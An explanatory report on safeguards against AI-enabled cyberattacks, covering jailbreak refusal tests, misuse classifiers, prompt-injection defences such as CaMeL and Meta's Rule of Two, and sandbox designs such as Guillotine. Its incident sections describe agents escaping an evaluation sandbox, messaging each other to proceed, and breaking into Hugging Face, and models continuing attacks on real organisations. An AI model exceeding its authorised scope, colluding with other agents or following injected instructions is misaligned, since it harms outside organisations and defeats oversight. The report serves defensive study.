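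OpenAI expects some users to spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts or products, with each step looking acceptable by itself. So it also looks for patterns across an account, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. Accounts that cross a set threshold get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban it.

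Many people use a model through another company's product. If that company gives OpenAI an identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the product's other users. Another monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, which can happen even when the user is honest.

### How often Astra refused

In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

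The comparison still somewhat favors Astra. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts and instructed them to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol could be expected to do badly. OpenAI also uses such attacking models in Astra's training, although half the test prompts came from one that was not used there. The results do not show how often either model refuses harmful requests in normal use, and they exclude the classifiers, which would have blocked some of the answers.

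A refusal rate of 91.5% also protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who made five attempts would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse a similar one. Developers have good reason to monitor accounts, because a person who needs many attempts gives them many chances to notice.

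Outside testers have examined some of the safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

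These tests are better evidence than a developer's benchmark because the testers had a reason to find problems, and the four companies could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. But OpenAI reports the results to the public, and it also set the criteria for the four companies. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it then added protections against them. The company expects some jailbreaks will always exist, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

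### A hundred malicious sessions in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones:

*true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95*

*false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000*

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and the classifier still misses five malicious sessions. At ten minutes per alarm, human review would take about 1,700 hours. If the company had that many sessions every day, it would need about 210 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading innocent users' work.

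A second, more careful check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of the malicious sessions that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. About 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which four people could review, but the service would miss about ten malicious sessions instead of five. This is roughly why a developer would put a slow model behind a fast classifier. However, the calculation assumes that the two make different mistakes, and both could easily flag an honest analyst's request for an exploit.

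Reviewing whole accounts instead of single sessions also helps. Suppose the sessions come from a million accounts with ten sessions each, and ten of these accounts are malicious. If reviewers check only accounts with at least three flagged sessions, they will find almost every malicious one, and if errors were random, they would see less than one false alarm on average. In reality, security staff and virologists are wrongly flagged repeatedly because their normal work resembles misuse.

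Tiered access also affects how many alarms are false. Suppose only approved customers can use exploit development, and ten of their 10,000 sessions are malicious. If the original classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would produce about ten true alarms and ten false ones. But these customers routinely ask for exploits, so it might wrongly flag 5% of their honest sessions, or about 500. A classifier for this group needs to detect something other than exploits, such as a target that the customer has no permission to test. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI has added checks of this kind to GPT-6 Cyber, comparing the model's behaviour with the user's authorisation.

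Because most alarms are false, the first response should be mild. Refusing one answer or asking for verification only slightly inconveniences an honest user, whereas banning 10,000 innocent customers would do serious damage.

Banks face the same problem when they look for card fraud. They compare each payment with the customer's usual spending, and if one looks strange, they can message the customer to confirm it. An honest customer can reply in seconds, so the bank can tolerate many false alarms. An AI developer can also compare a session with the account's past behaviour, and can ask the owner about a strange session if it suspects that someone has stolen the account. But it can rely very little on the owner's answer if the owner is the suspect.

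Banks also learn which fraudulent payments they missed, because customers report them, and they can use those reports to improve their systems. The victim of an AI-written exploit usually does not know which model wrote it, so the model's developer may never learn of the misuse it missed. A bank can also often refund a stolen payment, but a hospital that loses access to its patient records for an afternoon cannot reverse the resulting harm.

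### Dishonest users, stolen accounts and small defenders

The most basic objection to tiered access is that identity checks don't reveal intent, so they would not exclude a hospital analyst who plans to sell an exploit. Verification does make her easier to find afterwards and a ban harder to evade, since she would need a new identity as well as a new email address. This may deter someone with a career to lose, but it will not deter a foreign intelligence officer who has taken a job at an approved company.

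Accounts can also be stolen, and a trusted account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI's requirement for a physical key makes it much harder to take over an individual's account remotely. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests from other software must by default come from networks that the customer has registered. Neither measure helps much if an intruder controls the analyst's computer while she is logged in. The developer then has to notice a change in how the account is used.

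Strict access is hardest on small defenders. A large bank has staff to fill in applications and can wait several weeks. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no organisation to vouch for him, and so usually can't apply for the strongest tier at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic accepts individual researchers for Defense Access if they have reported flaws before, but a beginner has no such record. OpenAI admitted before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

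OpenAI has committed $1 billion to help such defenders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* lists local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among those who can register for access, training and technical help. Applicants must still pass the vetting, and according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

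The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a point where an open model can do the same work, because refusing a defender then protects nobody. The complaint is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because giving everyone access would give attackers those abilities too. A developer could reasonably move tasks into less restricted tiers as open models become able to do them, and keep the slowest and strictest vetting for tasks that only its newest model can do.

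## How is an AI agent kept within the authority its user gave it?

An honest analyst with an approved account can still do damage if her agent follows someone else's instructions. Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models, in ordinary software that had more authority than its users.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

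The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It later went wrong because the compiler ran with two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which set to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to that file. A user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because he never had one.

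Prompt injection makes an AI agent a confused deputy. The agent holds its user's permissions and reads text written by strangers, but it cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following. Because it may take instructions from anything it reads, it is more exposed than the compiler in the original confused deputy example, which took file names only from its users.

### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

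Websites have long faced a similar-looking attack called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form, such as in the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the database a command with a gap in it and supply the surname separately. The database never treats what goes into the gap as a command.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model receives both as a single text and predicts what comes next. A developer can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore commands inside them. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are just more text, and the model may still follow the commands.

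David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable". Tymshare could repair its compiler, but he doubts anyone will ever fully repair a model, so he advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. He also likes a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A hospital would not let a stranger search its files, so its agent should not be able to search them while reading a stranger's email.

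### Narrow credentials that expire

An agent can misuse only the authority it has. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, advises against giving them passwords or other long-lived credentials. It describes a different arrangement:

1. When a user gives the agent a job, the system creates a task token tied to that user, that running copy of the agent and the permitted purpose.
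2. When the agent needs something, such as a mailbox, the software around it exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that covers only that resource and action.
3. The mailbox system makes its own check of whether the credential permits the action.
4. When the job ends, the temporary authority expires.

The credentials stay out of the text the model reads, so a planted instruction cannot make the model repeat them. But narrow credentials cannot prevent every misuse of a permission the job requires, such as an email assistant's permission to send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes the same weakness in sandboxes, where a hijacked agent can leak sensitive data in a plausible-looking message if the sandbox permits outgoing mail. So something must also check what the agent sends and to whom.

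### Tool calls checked by ordinary code

In the architecture described earlier, the tool broker makes this check. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) built a detailed version and illustrated it with an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to a manager for approval.

A gateway stores the invoice and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary of details such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. The model proposes sending the numbered document to the manager. The gateway adds the user's identity, writes out the whole request in a fixed form and computes a fingerprint of it with a secret key. A policy engine then approves or refuses that exact request. An executor, the only component that can send email, recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches and that the approval is recent and unused. If these checks pass, it replaces the reference number with the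 invoice and sends the message. If the model changes the recipient after approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the executor refuses.

The reference number resembles Hardy's capability because the model can pass the invoice along but can't open it. This protects against leaks that a check on outgoing email would miss, such as a secret that one agent passes to another. Ma and Schmid ran 496 attacked cases from AgentLeak, a test of such leaks. Secrets leaked in 94% of the cases without protection and in 3.2% with SecureClaw.

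If the rules allow the agent to send invoices to any manager, a hijacked agent can still choose the wrong one. The summaries also contain text from the original document, so a planted instruction may survive in them, although the gateway removes some suspicious markings.

### One hostile email

Suppose a hospital manager tells her AI assistant, "Summarise today's email from the pump supplier and send the summary to Priya." The email gives delivery dates, but it also contains an instruction to the assistant, in white text she can't see, to forward the hospital's network plans to an outside address.

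Without protection, the assistant puts the email into the same text as Priya's request. The model treats the hidden line as part of the task, finds the plans, attaches them to a message and calls the email tool. The login is valid, so the mail server sends the message. Priya still gets her summary, so she may not notice anything wrong.

A filter scans the email before the model reads it. If the hidden line resembles known attacks, the filter blocks the email and the plans stay in the hospital. But the attacker can rewrite the line as a routine request for documents ahead of a maintenance visit. A real supplier might send the same request, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block legitimate mail. Once the line gets through, the filter offers no further protection. Filters have performed poorly against attackers who adapt, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard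 and colleagues, 2026) describes defences based on recognising patterns as fragile.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL takes a different approach and does not try to recognise the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. In the manager's case, the steps would be:

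1. A planning model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, summarises it, looks up Priya's address and sends the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches two tags to it, one for where it came from and one for who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The hidden line may fool this model, but the model can only return text, and the interpreter tags that text too.
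4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy, a few lines of code that examine the tool, its inputs and their tags and then allow or refuse the call.

The network plans stay where they are because no step in the program opens them, and the model that wrote the program never received the hidden line. CaMeL thus works much like a parameterised query, with the program as the command and the email only supplying a value for it.

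The tags matter when the value that fills the gap could itself cause harm. Suppose the manager instead asks the assistant to send a service report to the address given in the supplier's email. The program correctly takes the recipient from the email, so an attacker who controls the email can supply his own address. Separating the two models does not prevent this. The tags let CaMeL's interpreter detect that the address came from an untrusted source and block the report if a policy requires a trusted recipient.

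That policy would block the same action even if the email were genuine, because the supplier's real address would come from the same source. Priya's original request for a summary would also fail if the hospital's policy let the contents of an email go only to people who received it.

If the policy allows the summary, the attacker can still influence its content. He could make the quarantined model write that the supplier has new bank details, and Priya might believe it.

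### Six design patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several ways to separate an agent's decisions from the text it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
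|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the user's own request contains the attack |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
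| Dual model | A planner with tools never reads outside text, and a reader without tools does | The text or values that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first step, in which the model still reads the request |

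The map-reduce pattern limits the harm a hostile file can do by restricting the answers a model can give after reading it. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file, a single hostile file can take over the whole task. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice", the worst that can happen is for a hostile file to be mislabelled as an invoice.

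These patterns work by giving up some of an agent's flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. This approach suits an email assistant, which can usually plan its steps from the user's request alone, much better than the hospital's flaw-finding agent, which has to read the code before it can plan its search.

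Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same difficulty, because the windows that will appear are unpredictable. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write out fallback steps for many possible screens. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for the office tasks on which researchers usually test CaMeL. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

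The planner's program still made decisions based on what another model reported seeing, and attackers could exploit that. For example, a fake cookie notice could make the agent run a branch that the planner had written for real ones. Foerster and colleagues left out policies like CaMeL's because the same click might close a window or delete a file, so a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

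### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test that needs no special software. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The manager's assistant has all three properties, and removing any one of them would stop the theft of the network plans. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private files, or send mail only to trusted recipients. If a job needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. An agent can also change which of the properties it has during a session. For example, it might research a question on the web and then permanently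 lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

The rule is easy to apply, but its simplicity leaves gaps. The first property is hard to remove completely, because even a trusted supplier may have lost control of its email account. The rule also focuses on harm to the agent's user or owner. An agent that has no private data satisfies the rule even if it reads strangers' code and can connect to the internet, but if it can write exploits, it could attack other people's computers. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents helping attackers or making mistakes, and also recommends least privilege and defence in depth.

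### Security gained and tasks lost

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. It gives an agent ordinary tasks, plants hostile instructions in the data and checks what the agent did. Published runs of the full set cover 97 tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports results for Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls. *aiAuthZ* (2026) used 20 banking cases per setting to test a gateway that runs on a separate machine and permits only listed actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies off and then on.

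| Defence and source | Models | Successful attacks, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| SecureClaw, by Ma and Schmid | GPT-4o mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| Gateway, in *aiAuthZ* | Two models from 2026 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |
| CaMeL's policies, tested by Garby and colleagues | Two models | Some → none in completed runs | About twice as many → 37.5% |

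The models and tasks differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. But checks outside the model clearly stop most of these attacks, though the resulting loss in completed tasks ranges from small to severe. Agents under attack completed more of their users' tasks with Progent or SecureClaw than without, probably because a hijacked agent also fails to do what its user asked.

The benchmark could not show any security benefit from the gateway, because both models resisted the planted instructions without it. The gateway could only make the results worse, and it did so by blocking a legitimate payment to a new payee. Resisting this attack doesn't show that new models are safe, because developers have known about it for years and a real attacker would write something new.

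Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that it solved 77% of tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues reran it without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97. At least 17 of the failures were harmless tasks that CaMeL's policies blocked. In 22 others, the planner's program did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would help with those 22, but it would not stop the policies from blocking harmless tasks.

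Some blocked tasks may be impossible to do safely. A few of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. A defence can complete such a task only by trusting the file. CaMeL's low score on the banking tasks therefore partly reflects the benchmark's choice of tasks, and a hospital that never gives its assistant such tasks would have fewer of them blocked.

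Garby and colleagues also found that much of the protection comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never use, so a good score on those cases is little evidence that a defence's policies work. With the policies off, two of these 97 attacks still succeeded, because the planner had written a program that carried out whatever instructions a file contained.

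There is less evidence of adoption than of performance on benchmarks. OpenAI's guide recommends that companies use narrow credentials and independent checks, and David C points developers to CaMeL and the design patterns. Google has published CaMeL's code, and other researchers have extended it. But advice to customers does not show how many follow it, and the CaMeL results above come from research tests, where blocked tasks do not frustrate real users.

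### Gaps in tracking and in single checks

CaMeL's protection depends on its tags following every piece of information, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in this tracking. The interpreter tags a value when a program changes it, but an unchanged value can also reveal a secret if the program would have changed it had the secret been different. The software that restarts failed programs also runs outside the tracking. Whether a program failed can reveal something about a secret, so repeated restarts could leak the whole secret bit by bit.

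They responded by building an agent on a small programming language in which every value carries a tag, and used proof-checking software to verify that the tracking is sound. On the banking tasks, the agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without CaMeL's policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It does this partly with an explicit command that marks a value as trusted, which a reviewer can find in the program. Both successful attacks used that command, in a task where the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file. No tracking system can distinguish a genuine payment request from a false one if the user has said to obey the file.

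Researchers can also check a program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to reject programs that would send data where it isn't allowed to go. TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without needing a separate planner. It failed one attack test, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that an attacker had edited to recommend another. This counted as a successful attack, although the policy allowed users to see reviews.

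A policy that looks at one tool call at a time cannot enforce a rule about a whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues added such rules to CaMeL. For a security team, one might be:

*always: if the agent isolates a computer, the incident team has already approved it*

Their software turns the planner's program into a map of every path it could take and searches the map for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it shows that path to the planner, which can write a better program before any tool runs. In a test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose mostly rules that CaMeL can't enforce, so the result shows that the extension works as intended but not how often it would matter.

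### Human approval

Almost every scheme leaves some decisions to a person. The manager's assistant could show her each message before sending it, and she would probably stop one that would send the network plans to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a light burden at a desk, because she asked for the message and expects to review it. Reviewing is much harder if the assistant reads the message aloud.

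A person who carefully reads what they are approving can still miss an attack. Stolen data can be hidden in characters that do not appear on the screen, and the person may not understand a technical command they have to approve. An email could ask a colleague to ignore a security alert, even though emailing a colleague looks safer than emailing a stranger.

Users are less likely to read approval requests carefully when the requests are frequent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither source measures this effect for AI agents, so its size is uncertain. But hospitals already see the problem with prescribing software, whose warnings doctors often dismiss.

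Suppose the assistant asks the manager for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is hostile. She will see a hostile one about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. If the assistant asks only when a file is about to leave the hospital or an address comes from an untrusted source, she might see three requests a day. The same hostile request would then be one of 150, and she would have time to read it.

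CaMeL's tags are useful here. When a policy finds an untrusted address, the system could prompt the manager instead of refusing, and use the tags to show her that the address came from the supplier's email. She could then phone the supplier to check the address. This would allow some of the tasks that strict policies block, but each would depend on her attention.

The request must also describe what will happen. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Send 14 network plans to an address you have never used?" gives the manager the information she needs, which "Allow email?" leaves out. The system should then tie her approval to that exact message, as SecureClaw does, so the agent cannot change the recipient after she approves it.

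Some agents work in the background or make too many decisions for anyone to review. Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually approve such agents' actions. An oversight agent doesn't get tired, but a hostile email that misleads the original agent may mislead it too. OpenAI's guide allows a model to review actions and recommend that a person look at them, but it doesn't allow this review to be the only protection against an action that must never happen automatically.

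## Can isolation hold a model that is able to find security flaws?

A person or model reviewing an agent's actions will sometimes miss something. Isolation is supposed to limit the resulting damage by running the agent where it cannot reach anything important.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate networks

Developers build sandboxes mainly from three kinds of barrier. One is the container, which gives a program its own view of the computer's files and running processes. The program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Containers are fast and use few resources, but a flaw in the kernel may let the program escape.

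A virtual machine imitates a computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs it and divides the real hardware among several virtual machines. To escape, a program must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware, which usually offer fewer points of attack than a kernel does. Network separation limits where a program can connect. A firewall may block most connections, or the machine may have no outside connection.

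Cloud companies rent virtual machines to strangers, and escapes from them are rare. This is good evidence that the barriers work, but it comes from a period when finding a new flaw took a skilled person a lot of time. An ordinary program can exploit only the flaws its author knew about, so operators could assume that a confined program would not discover a new flaw in its barrier while running. That assumption is unsafe for a model like Astra, which broke out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's assessments.

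Developers also run models many times. Even if a model escaped in only one of every 50,000 runs, a batch of 141,000 runs would contain about three escapes.

A sandbox with no openings would be the easiest to defend, but an agent inside it could do little useful work. The hospital's agent needs access to source code, the test copy of the record system and software tools. Each service it can reach becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a flaw in that service could let the agent escape even if the hypervisor has no flaws.

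### The Guillotine design

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for models that might try to escape. The paper assumes that a malicious model will study its sandbox to find a way out, so the design hides as much of the sandbox as possible. The design combines special processors, a small supervising program and physical switches, and the paper calls for laws requiring developers of dangerous models to use all three.

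On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and its virtual machines use the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in shared parts of the core, such as the caches that hold recently used data, and these traces can reveal secrets. Guillotine gives the model and the supervisor separate cores and memory. No wiring connects the model's cores to the supervisor's memory, so no software flaw can let the model read that memory. The supervisor can pause the model's cores, read or change their contents, run them one instruction at a time, and switch them off. It also prevents the model from adding new program code while running, a restriction meant to stop the model from improving itself.

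The model reaches everything else through ports. To use a disk, a network or even the graphics processors that do most of its calculations, it writes a request in a small area of shared memory. A supervisor core reads the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. Each port covers one device, much like Hardy's capabilities, and the supervisor can log everything that passes through. The supervisor also limits how fast requests arrive, so the model cannot overwhelm it.

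Before anyone loads a model, the administrators' console uses remote attestation to check the processor and the supervising program. Inspectors would also visit regularly, because a model might persuade a technician to alter the machine or add hardware to it.

The system has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens to the model | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its approved ports under supervision | Not applicable |
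| Probation | The supervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of them | Lift the restrictions |
| Severed | It loses every port, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine them | Restore the ports |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the system also damages the cables | Replace the cables |
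| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machines and their supporting equipment | Impossible |

The severed level would be particularly useful after an incident, because it prevents the model from doing anything outside its own cores while preserving the contents of memory as evidence. Switching off the computer would erase much of that memory.

The console and the supervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. A model that cut the administrators' connection would therefore shut itself down. A faulty cable would also cause a shutdown, so a hospital using such a system would have to tolerate some unnecessary outages.

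### Five votes to loosen, three to tighten

Seven administrators control the isolation level. At least five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. The supervising program can tighten isolation without them but can never loosen it.

Suppose a model has deceived or corrupted *k* of the seven:

*corrupted administrators can loosen isolation only if k ≥ 5*

*honest administrators can still tighten it if 7 − k ≥ 3, so k ≤ 4*

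Loosening isolation takes five of the seven administrators' votes, and tightening it takes three. If four administrators are corrupted, they cannot loosen isolation, and the three honest ones can still tighten it. If a fifth is corrupted, the five can loosen isolation and the remaining two cannot tighten it. Requiring six votes to loosen isolation would stop those five from releasing the model, but they could still block further restrictions.

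The rule makes mistaken shutdowns much easier than mistaken releases. If each administrator independently had a 10% chance of being fooled, at least five would be fooled about 1 time in 5,700, and at least three about 1 time in 39. Real mistakes would be less independent, because all seven would probably read the same reports.

Three corrupted or mistaken administrators could also destroy a data centre, because the rule as written sets no higher threshold for immolation, the tightest level. Requiring more votes for the two levels that damage equipment would reduce this danger, and three administrators could still cut the model off by using the offline level.

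### Guillotine's cost and its missing detector

Mickens and colleagues have designed Guillotine but report no prototype. It draws partly on existing work, since other researchers have proved mathematically that certain small hypervisors are free of common kinds of error. But it would need new processors, and nobody has measured how much its supervised ports would slow a model down. The delay could be large because even requests to the graphics processors go through the supervisor. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and suggest that the law could reduce the liability of companies that use it.

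A bigger weakness is that the design does not specify how to recognise misbehaviour. A detector watches the model and raises an alarm, and the rest of the system responds. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box, although it is part of the trusted computing base. They suggest several options, including checking the model's inputs and outputs and interrupting an answer when the model's internal activity looks dangerous. They say the best choice depends on the model.

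If the detector misses an attack, the model stays at the standard level with all its approved ports, and the switches don't help. If it raises too many false alarms, the service will keep stopping and the administrators may start to ignore the alarms. Heartbeats help only when the connection to the console fails, because a misbehaving model can leave them running normally.

### OpenAI's sandbox and its package service

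The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had no internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service could reach the internet. OpenAI assumed that agents would use the service only to install software, but these agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to get online.

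The company had therefore connected the sandbox to the weak point on purpose. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this access was "entirely unnecessary". A developer can instead copy approved packages into a store with no outside connection. Staff then have to keep the store up to date, and an agent will sometimes need a tool that nobody included, but these drawbacks seem small for tests of attack skills.

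OpenAI also assumed that agents on different tasks would work separately, but the agents exchanged messages through the package service, which made one agent's discovery available to the others. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but the others carried on.

Guillotine systems reject connections to each other, partly to stop models from cooperating. That rule alone would not have stopped the agents from exchanging messages, since they needed only a service they could all reach. A supervisor that logged traffic on every port could have recorded the messages, but someone would still have had to recognise what they meant.

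A third assumption was that internal tests needed fewer safeguards than a public product. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later calculated that its monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate is for the system in place in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident. In a separate later test, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

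The agents were also much more persistent than OpenAI expected. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. An agent that cannot solve its task has more reason to look for a way around it, so a test with impossible tasks needs stronger isolation than its subject matter suggests.

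OpenAI staff had seen some of this activity before the break-in. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July, after the package service failed, security staff removed one route that the agents had used, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. By 8 July, the agents were online again. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that response did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

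Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger sandboxes for code that a model has written and for software that a model's output could compromise. The company has also removed some vulnerable shared services and added network controls designed so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet. It is developing ways for its own models to attack these boundaries continuously. Models are well suited to this because testing with ordinary software would rest on the old assumption that nothing inside the boundaries will find a new flaw.

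### Anthropic's tests without a barrier

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, covering six runs, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models did not have to break out, because the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection.

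Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which gave them some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently to evidence that the company was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered whether its plan would be a real attack but convinced itself that everything was simulated, and its code ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke in, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

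In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. That judgment fits the missing barrier, but it is generous to Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says the company was still analysing the incidents in depth.

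A basic check from inside the environment could have revealed the connection before the first run. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In response, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and said it would expand its monitoring of test records and check outside suppliers more rigorously.

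Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious cases, some of them on American government websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction and got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, but it gives few details because the organisations asked it not to share them and because they could expose weaknesses.

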